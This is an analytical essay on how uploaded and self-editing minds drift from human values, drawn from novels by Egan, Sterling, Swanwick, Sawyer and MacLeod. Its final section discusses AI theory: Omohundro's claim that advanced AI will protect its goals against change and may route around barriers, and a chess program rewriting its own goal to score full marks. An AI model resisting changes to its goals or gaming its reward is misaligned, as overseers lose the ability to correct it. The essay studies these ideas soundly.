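The claim that he harms nobody is also questionable. The program that changed Hawthorne tested and discarded a few billion partial versions of his brain, and Kate told him not to let that bother him. Egan doesn't say whether they felt anything. But when Thomas reads that doctors tested Durham's drugs on fifteen partial brain models, which together made up a whole brain, he wonders what Durham imagines happened to them. Giving Peer his peace of mind may have seriously harmed other minds, however briefly they existed.

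Peer describes himself as a series of people, which makes the defence even harder. If he is right, each new vocation ends somebody who was absorbed in the last one, such as a mathematician who might have had more theorems to prove. If he is instead one person with changing interests, nobody dies when the exoself replaces carpentry with something else, and he resembles the man in the shed. Peer's defenders could point out that the carver knows a change is coming and doesn't mind, but the exoself that will replace him also controls what he minds.

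## What keeps minds stable in Diaspora, and what changes them?

In *Permutation City*, Peer edits himself with almost nobody around to object, whereas the software minds in *Diaspora* (1997) live in a society with parents, friends, fashions and nine centuries of practice at changing themselves. They know that their values can decay and have tools to prevent it, but the same tools can also change what someone wants. The novel's most striking change happens to Inoshiro, who for a time seems to care more about human beings than most other software minds do.

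### The branches of humanity

When the story opens in 2975, humanity has split into the three branches described in the *Publishers Weekly* review of *Diaspora*. *Fleshers* have biological bodies, often with altered genes. *Gleisners* are conscious software in human-shaped robots. *Citizens* are software minds who live in *polises*, computers that each hold a whole society. Most fleshers moved into the polises centuries earlier, in a migration called the Introdus.

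Citizens run about eight hundred times faster than fleshers. When a flesher mentions a ten-year plan for his city's crops, a citizen tells him that ten years would seem like about eight thousand. Most citizens have no gender, and Egan refers to them with invented pronouns such as "ve".

The groups that Egan, in *Diaspora*, describes have very different policies on changing their minds.

| Group | What its members change, and what they keep |
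|---|---|
| Konishi polis | Citizens have no sense of touch or balance and regard simulated solid bodies as a kind of coercion. Each chooses their own edits. |
| Ashton-Laval polis | Its citizens' minds have a different architecture from Konishi's. Its library offers a program that helps outsiders enjoy its art. |
| Carter-Zimmerman polis | Almost everyone keeps a simulated body that feels solid, and the polis's doctrine takes physics seriously. |
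| Gleisners | They keep robot bodies and are determined not to become citizens. |
| Bridgers | These fleshers alter their children's brains slightly in every generation, but try to keep everybody in contact. |
| Dream apes | Their flesher ancestors cut back the brain's language centres, and the dream apes can no longer modify themselves. |

The fleshers drift too, despite having bodies. Liana Zabini, a bridger who specialises in how brains develop, thinks fleshers are probably drifting apart faster than citizens are. Some groups care about such different things that they can barely understand each other, even with translation software. The bridgers try to fill the gaps between these groups. Each bridger can talk easily to some neighbours, who can talk to others, so any two of the 12,093 people in their city, Atlanta, can communicate through at most four intermediaries. This keeps people in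 contact but still lets their values change.

### A mind grown from a seed

Yatima, the main character, was grown by a program called the conceptory rather than uploaded from a person. The novel's first chapter, also published separately as *Orphanogenesis* (Egan, 1997), describes how the conceptory grows new citizens from *mind seeds*, strings of instructions that work like a genome. Konishi's founders translated the first seeds from human DNA and lost some of the variety of human minds in the process.

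A seed has a billion short fields, and each field holds one of sixty-four possible codes:

- *Infrastructure fields* have only one code that is known to work. They build the mental architecture that all of Konishi's citizens share.
- *Trait fields* allow several codes with known effects, for example on temperament or taste.
- *Indeterminate fields* have only ever held one code, so nobody knows what a different code would do.

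Most citizens have parents, who decide some of their traits, but Yatima has no parents. The conceptory sets Yatima's traits at random and puts random codes into a thousand indeterminate fields to find out what they do. In *Diaspora by Greg Egan*, a post on a science fiction forum, stevebowers (2018) called Yatima a "procedurally-generated mind", one that a program assembles by following rules.

The growing mind explores the polis library with two drives, one for novelty and one for recurring patterns, and repeats whatever balances them. Later it looks for somebody who will answer it, and three citizens, Inoshiro, Gabriel and Blanca, teach it a game about names. The conceptory checks the mind after every stage of growth. At the 5,023rd check, it meets the polis's definition of self-awareness and becomes a citizen.

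The inheritance argument doesn't strictly cover Yatima, who starts without any person's memories or desires and inherits only what the founders translated from DNA, plus the results of chance. Yet Yatima grows up curious, proud of solving problems, fond of friends and capable of shame. Apparently a mind that was never human can have human motives if somebody copies the parts of the human design that produce them.

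But the designers also decide what to leave out. Konishi's citizens have lost most of the brain's machinery for handling physical objects, and Yatima's concept of death is barely developed. Inoshiro jokes that parents will soon be asking for Yatima's "nice compliant" settings. A child given them would be compliant from the start because of a fashion among parents.

### How an outlook works

Yatima soon learns how a citizen can change after birth. Inoshiro wants a companion at an exhibition by Hashim, an Ashton-Laval artist whose work Yatima finds incomprehensible. Yatima could appreciate it, Inoshiro says, by running the right *outlook*, an add-on program that changes what a citizen values and finds beautiful. It works in stages:

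1. Inoshiro hands over the address of the outlook in the form of a flower. Yatima's exoself copies the outlook and examines it.
2. The exoself draws maps of Yatima's mind before and after the change. Spheres stand for concepts, and the outlook would make some larger and others smaller. The concept of death would become ten times larger.
3. The exoself estimates the risk of parasitism, meaning roughly that the outlook might keep itself running at its user's expense. The risk seems low, though the exoself can't guarantee this. Yatima ought to be able to stop after a short trial.
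4. Yatima runs the outlook. A thin cloud, some distant trees and the wind in the grass suddenly stand out, and the balance between the concepts in Yatima's mind shifts.

Hashim's work shows two figures who keep changing, becoming parent and child, friends, lovers, and human and robot, until the ground splits and separates them. Yatima hears a cry of grief and then realises it was Yatima's own. Some of the emotion lasts after the outlook stops, but Yatima still wants to be a mathematician and, unlike Carver in "Axiomatic", doesn't go back for a permanent change.

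The main purpose of outlooks is to prevent drift, and experiments like these are a side benefit. Citizens inherited flexibility from fleshers, and after about a dozen human lifetimes even a robust personality tends to fall apart. If a lifetime is eighty years, a citizen reaches that point after little more than a year of outside time. Radiya, who teaches Yatima geometry, uses an outlook to stay interested in mathematics. Inoshiro warns Yatima that a mathematician's outlook will remove all other interests, but Yatima thinks of it as more like a spine than a straitjacket.

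The founders could have built permanent stabilisers into every mind, but they feared this would produce tribes of monomaniacs, all controlled by a handful of self-replicating ideas. They instead let each citizen choose a stabiliser, called an outlook, if and when they felt the need for one. This is a reasonable compromise, but an outlook reinforces the values its user holds when they install it, so someone who has already drifted a long way may choose one that makes the change last.

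An outlook can also become permanent without a lock, because only its user can remove it and it changes what the user wants. One that made its user love solitude, for instance, might lead them to avoid the friends who would have advised them to remove it.

### What happens to Inoshiro

Inoshiro's first change happens without an outlook. When Yatima is six days old by the outside calendar, or about thirteen years at a citizen's speed, the two of them borrow abandoned robot bodies and visit Atlanta. They decide not to give themselves full bodily senses, because losing these on their return would feel too much like death. But after a day of signals from the robot's surface, Inoshiro's mind has begun to treat that surface as skin. Inoshiro sits down in the undergrowth at the border and refuses to go home.

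Yatima could order a drone to take Inoshiro back by force. Yatima also has a snapshot of Inoshiro's mind, made a few hours earlier in case of an accident, and could wake that version in the polis and abandon this one. Instead Yatima erases the snapshot and waits. After almost an hour Inoshiro gets up and walks out.

Twenty-one years later, a gleisner astronomer discovers that two neutron stars are about to collide, with four days' warning. The radiation will destroy the ozone layer over half the Earth. Inoshiro wants to go back and warn the bridgers, but Yatima at first feels only weary resignation, since fleshers have always died. Yatima doesn't recognise the name Atlanta. Old memories had been crowding out new ones, so Yatima had let them sink until they no longer came to mind or influenced any attitude. After deliberately retrieving them, Yatima feels concern again, and shame at having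 been ready to do nothing.

Yatima's values had drifted here even though the drives behind them had not changed. Yatima still cared about friends, but had stored away the memories that made certain fleshers count as friends. Inoshiro, who had always been more willing to experiment, remembered them.

In the jungle outside Atlanta, Yatima and Inoshiro see a dream ape child hiding behind the leaves. Their robots carry tiny machines that can destroy a body as they scan it and upload its mind. Inoshiro wants to shoot the child with them, because nobody will ever be able to explain the danger to the child or ask for its consent. Yatima refuses. They struggle, both robots fall over, and the child runs away. When a bridger guard learns about the machines, he is so frightened that he and another guard cut off Yatima's robot arm, and only 15 of the 396 doses survive. At a worldwide meeting, one flesher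 accuses the visitors of inventing the whole story to drive people into the polises.

Then the burst arrives. According to Reboil's *Diaspora (novel)*, a short wiki page, Yatima uploads the mortally wounded Orlando Venetti, Liana's partner and the first bridger Yatima and Inoshiro met. The same page reports that Inoshiro afterwards adopts Buddhism and permanently loses the will to strive.

Nothing in Konishi's software would prevent a citizen from reversing such a change. But Inoshiro would first have to be dissatisfied and then make an effort to become someone else, and Inoshiro has given up on effort. No one else can reverse the change, because the rule that kept Inoshiro's parents from interfering also applies to friends. Yatima can still argue, but would have to appeal to something Inoshiro wants.

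Inoshiro's decision can be defended. Inoshiro has seen a catastrophe that good intentions and fast thinking could do little to stop. Thomas in *Permutation City* refuses relief from his guilt and suffers for centuries, which few friends would wish on Inoshiro. The desire for this kind of peace isn't alien either, since people have sought it for thousands of years.

Still, Buddhists traditionally count right effort as part of their path, and compassion is central to many of their traditions. Someone who has lost all will to strive has kept only part of Buddhist teaching. Inoshiro's pity for the dream ape and anger at other citizens' indifference were painful because they were about people who might die. If those feelings have gone too, the cure has removed Inoshiro's best qualities along with the willingness to kidnap a child for its own good.

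The younger Inoshiro would probably have been appalled. On the first visit to Atlanta, Inoshiro found what was evidently an old, crushed soft-drink can in the jungle. Inoshiro took it for the remains of an idea that had once infected whole nations, and burned it with the robot's hands as a precaution.

### A polis that stays attached to the world

Konishi's citizens generally think physics has nothing to do with them. The fountains in their simulated squares obey gravity or ignore it, depending on taste. That attitude makes it easy to forget the fleshers. While Yatima is still absorbing the news about the neutron stars, people in Carter-Zimmerman have already modelled the damage to the atmosphere and are trying to break into the fleshers' communications network to warn them.

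Danny Reviews recounts that, after the burst, Carter-Zimmerman sends copies of itself to other stars to find out what happened and whether anyone can be certain about the future. Some of the travellers alter themselves to enjoy the long voyage. This resembles Radiya's use of an outlook, since the travellers already have a goal and change other feelings to suit it. It could still go wrong, because a mind altered to love travelling might regret reaching its destination.

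Carter-Zimmerman's policy may keep its citizens' curiosity focused on something they can't edit. A Konishi artist can make a fountain do anything, but nobody can undo the neutron stars' collision. Mathematics has a similar effect on Yatima, who can find problems with fixed answers without leaving the polis.

### What holds the others steady

The rule against interference is the novel's clearest mechanism for keeping minds stable. Konishi's founders built it into the deepest level of the polis, so nobody could give a citizen a loyalty mod like Nick's in *Quarantine*. But the rule protects bad changes as well as good ones, so a citizen who goes mad may suffer for an immense time, too confused to ask for help or choose death. Outside the polis, the rule is only a habit. Yatima could have had Inoshiro dragged home from the jungle but chose not to.

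The seed also builds curiosity into every mind, but how well curiosity keeps a mind stable depends on what the mind is curious about. It steadies Yatima, who is mostly curious about mathematics, but Inoshiro's curiosity leads from one outlook to another. Some fleshers have rebuilt their brains just to find out what it would be like.

Yatima first goes to Atlanta out of friendship, fearing that the two friends will become strangers if Inoshiro goes alone. Friendship is also why Yatima returns twenty-one years later, but it isn't enough to save Inoshiro. Custom has even less influence, since citizens can filter out their parents' complaints, though Blanca's parents do pressure Blanca into a temporary break with Gabriel, who comes from Carter-Zimmerman.

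Finally, citizens can decline an edit. Yatima could instantly install other mathematicians' understanding and catch up with the best of them. But this would make Yatima "little more than a patchwork clone" who could only follow their ideas, so Yatima learns slowly instead. The freedom to refuse protects Yatima because Yatima already has a reason to refuse, but it doesn't protect someone who badly wants the edit, a desire Inoshiro may have after the burst.

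Yatima hopes for something firmer, and suspects that every mind has a hidden quantity that no experience or edit can alter. It would resemble a property of surfaces. Eight triangles covering a sphere have twelve edges and six corners, so the number of faces minus edges plus corners is two, and this total stays the same however much the sphere stretches or bends. For a ring-shaped surface, it is always zero. Yatima is still looking for the equivalent in minds twenty-one years later. But Yatima is trying to measure what makes successive mental states feel like one mind, which Inoshiro presumably still has despite no longer having the same values.

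Much of the remaining stability comes from Egan's own choices. Robin Hanson's argument about evolution among uploads depends on minds that multiply and compete. Egan's citizens have backups all over the solar system and little to fight over, and Radiya calls exponential growth a curse. If one polis had filled itself with copies of whoever reproduced fastest, good manners and friendship might not have mattered much. Egan also lets Yatima stay devoted to mathematics for twenty-one years, which is nearly 17,000 years at a citizen's speed and far longer than he has told readers minds can stay intact. An outlook could explain this, but Egan could just as plausibly have written a story in which the outlook failed.

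Egan had a good reason to keep some characters steady. Letson (2019), in *Russell Letson Reviews The Best of Greg Egan by Greg Egan*, quotes an afterword in which Egan says that most of the stories he selected for that collection are about the struggle to come to terms with being able to manipulate the physical basis of our values. A character has to stay recognisable long enough to struggle with anything. The novelist and critic Broderick (2000), in *what it's like to be uploaded*, thought that anyone with a new model of the uploaded experience would have to grapple with Egan's versions. The founders' dilemma about stabilisers deserves that kind of attention. Yatima's good character is weaker evidence, because Egan could simply write Yatima that way.

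### Paolo stops, and Yatima goes on

By the end of the novel, Yatima and a friend, Paolo, have left their own world far behind to follow an alien species, the Transmuters. Paolo decides to end his life. He has found what he came for, and he believes he has played out every possibility within himself, as the Transmuters did. He calls this completion, not death. Yatima considers joining him but isn't ready to stop.

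The critic Alan Jacobs discussed this scene in The New Atlantis twenty years after the book appeared. He noticed that Paolo assumes there is no reason to live once nothing new is left, and that Yatima never questions this. Jacobs traces this assumption to Romanticism and the Industrial Revolution. He quotes the critic Edward Mendelson, who argued that until about two hundred years ago hardly anyone linked repetition with boredom. If Jacobs is right, Paolo has outlived the human body but still holds a prejudice from a short period of human history.

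This would be an odd inheritance, since a passing fashion has outlasted instincts that took millions of years to evolve. But repetition matters more in the novel than Jacobs allows. Yatima's mind begins with a drive for recurring patterns as well as a drive for novelty, and the ancestral pleasures that outlooks draw on include rhythms such as days and seasons. Citizens therefore have the means to love repetition, and Paolo could presumably strengthen that love if he wished. Jacobs also says he knows of no science fiction novel that assumes repetition is enough. *Permutation City* comes fairly close when Peer makes table legs, though he needs his exoself to make him love them.

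Jacobs is more persuasive about the body. Before he dies, Paolo briefly takes the form of his human ancestors and immediately starts to tremble and sweat. He decides flesher instincts were a bad idea, changes back and laughs with relief. Jacobs argues that Paolo's body wants to go on living and enjoys the repetition that bores his mind. He denies that Paolo hates bodies, as the Gnostics of late antiquity supposedly did. Paolo values his ancestral form enough to try it one last time. Jacobs compares him to a Stoic, who knows the body is afraid and thinks reason should overrule it.

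A human Stoic keeps trembling while he decides, so he has time to consider whether his fear should affect the decision. Paolo removes his fear in a moment. It may have been only a reflex, with no bearing on whether his life was complete. But he could also have had company if he had continued, because a friend was going on. Yatima has no flesher past to return to and never had a body that could be afraid of dying, so Yatima's wish to continue must come from something else. Yatima's reasons for continuing may be no better than Paolo's for stopping, but Yatima can still change that decision later.

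## Did other fiction of the period show the same drift?

Egan wrote five of the eight works listed at the start, so his interest in self-editing may make it look more common in the period's fiction than it was. Four novels by other writers give a rough check on whether others gave the same causes for drift. They can't show how often science fiction described minds drifting from human wants, because there are only four and each was chosen as a candidate only because it is about changed minds. Matthews, surveying a much longer span of such fiction, found that it tends to end in either a grand unification of the species or its fragmentation. Bruce Sterling wrote about fragmentation, and Michael Swanwick imagined a completely unified Earth.

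### *Schismatrix*: strange bodies and familiar wants

In Sterling's *Schismatrix* (1985), the people who settled the solar system have redesigned themselves so thoroughly that they are arguably several species. Of the two main factions, the Shapers use genetic engineering and mental training, while the Mechanists use prostheses and software. The factions make many of these changes for their own purposes. The Shapers give the hero, Abelard Lindsay, experimental training as a diplomat and modify a woman called Kitsune to be an ideal prostitute.

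Neither change secures the loyalty the Shapers presumably wanted. Their specially trained diplomats commit treason so often that the whole group falls into disgrace. Kitsune secretly rules the bank she appears to serve, working through the remotely operated body of her brain-dead predecessor. Much later she grows into an entire habitat made of her own skin and flesh, but she still does roughly what she did at the bank, watching and controlling the habitat's residents.

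Some of the largest changes of mind in the book happen without technology. Lindsay's friend Philip Constantine starts out defending traditional human culture, then drops the cause and becomes a Shaper militant in pursuit of power. A duel with Constantine leaves Lindsay catatonic for years, and the treatment that restores his mind also removes his diplomatic training, the Shapers' main alteration to it. With that alteration gone, he wakes in a society that exists to preserve unmodified human life, but he wants to go beyond the human and leaves to join the post-humanists.

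The Superbrights are the best evidence for drift. The Shapers bred them to be far more intelligent than other Shapers, and the Superbrights invented a creed that called for destroying authority and later turned into terrorism. In response, the Shapers capped new genetic lines at an IQ of 200. Greater intelligence may have changed what the Superbrights wanted, though many people of ordinary intelligence have also wanted to destroy authority.

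At the end, Lindsay's colleagues turn themselves into fish-like creatures to live in the oceans of Europa, a moon of Jupiter. Lindsay can't bring himself to join them, and instead accepts an alien's invitation to explore the universe forever without a body. Constantine had predicted that Lindsay would leave before his project was finished, as he always had, so his decision to give up his body is entirely in character.

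### *Vacuum Flowers*: personalities for sale

In Swanwick's *Vacuum Flowers* (1987), programmers can write personalities and install them in people's brains. The heroine, Rebel Elizabeth Mudlark, is a recording of a dead woman. A corporation owns the recording and plans to sell it as entertainment. Rebel escapes by taking over the body of Eucrasia Walsh, who rents herself out to test new personality programs.

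Rebel lacks most of the dead woman's memories, but she badly wants to go on being herself, which is a deeply human desire. As Eucrasia's own personality begins to return, each woman's survival threatens the other's. This conflict would be just as frightening if neither woman had drifted from human values.

Rebel falls in love with Wyeth, a leader whose mind has become a team of four complementary personas. He can still lead people and take part in a love affair despite this drastic edit, so his wants remain recognisably human, as the protagonist's do in "Reasons to Be Cheerful".

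The Comprise, the single mind that rules Earth, presumably contains what used to be the planet's separate people. Vinge later called this part of the novel a nightmare. Rebel and Wyeth form an uneasy alliance with the Comprise, so its aims must overlap with theirs enough to bargain. But the alliance shows only what the Comprise wants from outsiders. There may be no answer to what any one of Earth's former citizens now wants, because the Comprise decides for everyone.

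The novel contains two dangers. Programs can change individuals without making them alien, but the individuals may not own the programs or even their own personalities. Merger threatens individual wants more directly, because it may leave no individual to have them.

### *The Terminal Experiment*: can anyone blame the edits?

Robert J. Sawyer's *The Terminal Experiment* (1995) comes closest to a controlled test of editing. Peter Hobson, a biomedical engineer in Toronto, has detected an electrical field leaving the brain at death, and he wants to know how an afterlife or immortality would affect a mind. He and Sarkar Muhammed, a friend who works on artificial intelligence, scan his brain and make three simulations, or sims:

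- *Spirit*, which represents life after death, lacks the neural networks that deal only with biological concerns.
- *Ambrotos*, which represents immortality, has no fear of ageing or death.
- The *control* has no alterations.

Bisson's original cover copy, in *Cover Blurb*, says the first sim has lost its memory of physical existence. Hobson and Sarkar's actual method goes further, because removing the networks that handle biological concerns would change what Spirit wants as well as what it remembers.

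All three sims escape into the world's computer networks. Hobson's wife, Cathy, has recently confessed to an affair with a colleague, Hans Larsen, and a therapist has traced her low self-esteem to neglect by her father. One of the sims hires a killer to murder Larsen and then Cathy's father. It later arranges an attack on Sandra Philo, the detective investigating the deaths. In the prologue, which Sawyer (1995) put online in *Opening Chapters*, Hobson tells the dying Philo that he knows which sim is guilty, but he doesn't name it. Sawyer doesn't name it in his *Book Club Guide* either, where he points out that a third of readers should guess correctly by chance. He instead asks whether they foresaw why the sim committed the murders, and what they thought of its reasons for expecting to get away with them.

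Knowing which sim is the killer only partly shows whether editing was to blame. If the control is guilty, the edits had nothing to do with the murders. If Spirit or Ambrotos is guilty, an edit may have removed something that restrained Hobson, such as a bodily revulsion at violence or a fear of dying. But no edit created the grievance. According to *bookrev* (2007), an online review, all three sims inherited Hobson's personal troubles. Fantasy Literature's *The Terminal Experiment by Robert J. Sawyer* also attributes the sims' aggression to his subconscious feelings, and compares the book to *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde*.

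The choice of victims supports this reading. A mind whose wants had become alien would have little reason to care who had slept with Cathy or whether her father had been kind to her. The killer has kept Hobson's jealousy and resentment and kills two people because of them, so the inheritance argument holds here.

Something must still have changed, because the living Hobson had the same grievance and killed nobody. SFBook's *The Terminal Experiment*, a hostile review from 1999, objects that the control loses all similarity to Hobson as soon as it runs on a computer. That goes too far, since the control still has his memories and his marriage, but the reviewer has found a real flaw in the experiment. Because all three copies are sims, comparing them can show what the edits did but not what becoming a sim did. That requires a comparison with the living man, who has a body that the police can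 arrest. A sim loose on the network has less to fear, and could act on a wish that Hobson would have kept to himself.

### *The Cassini Division*: whether to destroy what nobody understands

In Ken MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* (1998), the uploads have changed so much that their enemies can't work out what they want. Allbery (2023), in *The Cassini Division, by Ken MacLeod*, recounts how a group called the Outwarders uploaded themselves and ran their minds very fast. They took Jupiter's moon Ganymede apart and built a wormhole, a shortcut through space. Viruses broadcast from Jupiter then shut down nearly all the computers on Earth, which was already suffering from plagues and political conflict. Kara.Reviews' *The Cassini Division* describes other people whose minds were copied by force and put to work on the wormhole.

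By the twenty-fourth century, the builders have deteriorated with age and their successors are showing signs of activity. The Cassini Division, a military force, destroys anything that rises out of Jupiter's atmosphere. It uses mechanical computers because the posthumans can write viruses for any digital machine. One of its leaders, Ellen May Ngwethu, hates the posthumans, and the Division plans to strike first. Glenn (2020) notes in *Diamond Age 75 (53)* that the Division can't understand the posthumans' goals.

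Ellen has some good reasons for wanting to attack. The Outwarders have already ruined civilisation on Earth, and their descendants can think and act much faster than she can. If she waits for clear proof that they are hostile, it may come too late. Any message they send to reassure her might carry a virus.

But she would be killing an unknown number of minds for something that others did. After what Allbery calls "untold generations of fast evolution", the posthumans of her day may have little in common with the uploads who crashed Earth's computers. Allbery also sees no reason to expect them to share a single purpose, so some might be dangerous and others harmless. According to Fantasy Literature's *The Cassini Division by Ken MacLeod*, MacLeod gradually raises doubts about what kind of existence they have. If they have no experiences, destroying them would not be murder, but it would also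 be a mistake to say that they had come to want strange things.

Ellen's beliefs complicate her judgement. Her society follows a creed called the true knowledge, in which "life is aggression, and successful life is successful aggression". Anyone who believes this will expect a stronger neighbour to attack, whatever that neighbour is like. Ellen is also a few centuries old, because a change in her cells stops her ageing, yet she counts herself as human and regards uploads as a threat. She judges others by whether they have left the biological brain, which is not a direct test of their values.

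Reviewers of *The Cassini Division* disagreed about how far its posthumans had drifted. Publishers Weekly called them "godlike, possibly insane former humans", while the Danny Reviews review (2003) said they kept some continuity with their past. At the climax, Ellen decides to attack them. Shalizi (1999), in *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, loved the book but had no idea whether she was humanity's saviour, the biggest mass murderer in history, or both.

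### What the four novels blame

| Work | Route of change | Who controls it | How far wants depart from human ones | What does most of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Schismatrix* | Genes, training, prostheses and software | Factions, and later individuals | Much less than bodies do | Rivalry between factions and individuals |
| *Vacuum Flowers* | Personality programs; merger on Earth | A corporation and programmers; the Comprise | Little in Rebel; perhaps completely in the Comprise | Merger, and the ownership of personalities |
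| *The Terminal Experiment* | Copying, with edits to two of three copies | Hobson and Sarkar, until the sims escape | Little in the killer, who acts on Hobson's grudges | An old grudge in a mind that expects to escape punishment |
| *The Cassini Division* | Uploading, high speed and many generations | The Outwarders, who also force others into it | Unknown, perhaps very far | Speed, and each side's power over the other |

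None of the four novels presents self-editing as the main problem. In *The Cassini Division* and *Vacuum Flowers*, the problem is speed, power or merger. *Schismatrix* comes closest to treating changed minds as harmless, although its changed people often harm one another. *The Terminal Experiment* fits none of these groups well. Even if one of its edits contributed to the murders, Hobson and Sarkar chose that edit, and the sim had no say in it.

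The causes of drift in the four are closer to those in *True Names* and *Blood Music* than to those in *Permutation City*. Some writers were more cheerful about copying than Egan was. A review titled *Permutation City, Greg Egan* contrasts the despair of Egan's opening with the delight Sawyer's sims take in their new existence. The reviewer found the same enthusiasm in James L. Halperin's *The First Immortal*, and thought Egan's version more realistic than either.

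In all four novels, one danger is that other people control the change. The Shapers train Lindsay for their own ends, a corporation owns Rebel, Hobson edits sims who can't refuse, and the Outwarders put copied minds to forced labour. Laws against altering or copying people without their consent might address this danger, but they wouldn't protect Peer in *Permutation City* or Inoshiro in *Diaspora*, who agreed to their changes.

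## Why would a mind that chooses its own changes end up with alien wants?

Peer and Inoshiro drift by their own choice. On a simple view of choice, this should rarely happen, because a mind that can edit itself judges each edit by its current values and should refuse any that would betray them. Writers on artificial intelligence have developed this argument in the most detail, but it also applies to uploads if they choose their edits the same way.

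### Why such a mind should refuse

*Preference stability*, an article on the website LessWrong, explains the argument with a story about Gandhi. Someone offers him a pill that will make him want to kill people. He refuses because he expects that he would commit murders if he took it, and he thinks murder is bad. The later Gandhi would be happy with his new desires, but the present Gandhi is the one deciding, and he cares about the victims.

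The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced artificial minds will tend to protect their goals. He called this a "drive", meaning a tendency they will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. In a talk about the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagined an agent that loves books and an arsonist who gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against everything it had wanted before, so it has a strong reason to prevent the change. Omohundro also expected such minds to study themselves closely before editing anything, because an improvement that subtly altered a goal could spoil all their later behaviour.

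He allowed a few odd exceptions. A mind might give itself a real desire for revenge and let others know, so that they would be afraid to harm it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds bargains made under pressure. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated one might let the victor change some of its goals rather than be destroyed. These minds still follow their present values, giving up part of what they want in order to save the rest. An upload that couldn't pay for its computing time might easily receive such an offer.

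Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) put the argument in mathematical form in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They assumed an agent that can make any change to itself at any time, and proved that this freedom is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates what its changes will lead to and judges that future by its current goals. Their example is a chess program that discovers a bug in its interface that lets it type a command to replace its goal with one that gives it full marks whatever happens. The program would type the command if it judged the result by the new goal, but not if it judged by its current goal, because it would then stop winning games.

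People often fail the second condition. A woman who is tired of caring about a hopeless political cause may ask only whether she would be happier without the feeling, and she would be. An uploaded person would also start with conflicting desires. Suppose a man wants both to be a devoted father and to be free of all obligations. If he decides to end the conflict by removing one desire, he can't use his present values to choose which, because they are what conflict. Either edit would follow some of his values and could change him greatly.

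### Many small steps

Gandhi's pill changes him completely in one dose, but a mind could change just as much through a series of edits that each look trivial. Suppose, as an illustration, that each edit keeps 99 per cent of the mind's current values and that the losses compound. About half of its original values would remain after 69 edits, and about a tenth after 229, even though every self along the way approved a change that left it almost entirely intact.

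A mind would prevent this drift if it compared the result of each proposed edit with its original self, rather than its current one, and refused any edit that would leave less than 90 per cent of the original. If each edit keeps 99 per cent of the mind, ten edits leave 90.4 per cent and an eleventh would leave 89.5 per cent, so the mind stops after ten.

These numbers assume that every edit leads further away, but edits might partly cancel. If two in every five reverse an earlier edit, five edits take the mind only as far as one did before. If each edit instead goes in a random direction, and there are many possible directions, the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of edits, so a hundred edits take the mind about as far as ten in a straight line.

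| How the edits combine | Half the original values remain after | A tenth remains after | The 90 per cent rule halts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every edit leads further away | 69 edits | 229 edits | 10 edits |
| Two in five reverse an earlier edit | about 345 edits | about 1,145 edits | about 50 edits |
| Each edit goes in a random direction | about 4,800 edits | about 52,000 edits | about 110 edits |

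A mind that edited itself once a day, always in the same direction, would lose nine-tenths of its original values in less than eight months. If the edits went in random directions, this would take more than 140 years. But the edits probably wouldn't be random, since a mind that dislikes pain is likely to keep choosing edits that reduce it. Only a steady pull back towards its original values, which is roughly what an outlook provides in *Diaspora*, would keep the mind close to them indefinitely.

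Nobody knows how to measure a percentage of someone's values, and some values matter far more than others. Removing a mother's love for her child would change her more than fifty adjustments to her taste in music.

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander supposed that Gandhi would refuse a million dollars to become a murderer, but would accept a million to take a pill that made him 1 per cent less reluctant to kill. He would still be a pacifist, and he could give the money to charity. On reflection, he might decide to stop after five pills. But the man who decides about the sixth pill has only 95 per cent of Gandhi's pacifism, and he wouldn't much mind going down to 90. If each new Gandhi reasons like this, the last one goes on a killing spree.

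Alexander's remedy is a *Schelling fence*, an arbitrary limit that a person commits to in advance. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give a friend his most valuable possessions to destroy if he took more. A promise to himself might not be enough, because after taking the pills he would care less about the pacifism it protects. Alexander noticed that this later Gandhi would want to set his own fence at 90 per cent.

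The 90 per cent rule has the same weakness. An upload could strengthen the rule by storing an unedited copy of itself and giving the copy a veto. But Omohundro doubted that barriers would hold against an intelligent mind that wanted to change itself. He thought that even a mind built to feel revulsion at touching its own code might build other agents to do the thinking it could not do itself. A later self that wanted an eleventh edit might get around the veto in a similar way.

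A far-sighted Gandhi could avoid the problem. He can predict that the 95 per cent Gandhi and each later Gandhi will want more pills, so that the first pill probably leads to the murders. Unless he can build a reliable fence, he should refuse it. The first condition of Everitt and colleagues requires this, and an agent that met both conditions perfectly would not drift this way. Small steps therefore lead to disaster only if a mind doesn't look ahead, chooses badly when it does, or cares little about what it foresees.

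Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, worked out what happens when an agent looks ahead but chooses slightly badly. The agent values a benefit one step later at only a fraction, γ, of the same benefit now, and it may pick an option that falls short of the best one by up to a small amount, ε. Seen from the first step, a loss at step t counts for only γᵗ⁻¹ of its full size, so a loss of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ at that step looks like a loss of only ε, and the agent may accept a change that leads to it. The possible loss grows exponentially with time until it reaches the most the agent can lose.

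For example, let γ be 0.99, and let the agent gain at most 1 at each step. Its total gain, with discounting, is then at most 1/(1 − γ), or 100. If its first choice can fall short of the best by 1, its self at step 230 may fall short by 10, and by about step 460 it may lose all 100. Tětek and colleagues stressed that these are worst cases. They also found that if an agent chooses perfectly but has slightly mistaken beliefs or goals, its possible loss doesn't grow with time. In their model, the danger comes from making slightly careless choices while discounting the distant future, and people are prone to both.

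### Other ways to drift by choice

A mind can let chance decide what it will want, as Peer does when his exoself picks his next passion. If the mind values variety more than any particular pursuit, this choice follows from its present values, even though it may not approve of every possible result. The mind could give the process a list of forbidden results, but that would work only until the process picked a passion that made the mind want to drop the list. If each draw had a 1 per cent chance of picking such a passion, the chance that this had happened would be about 50 per cent after 69 draws and 90 per cent after 229.

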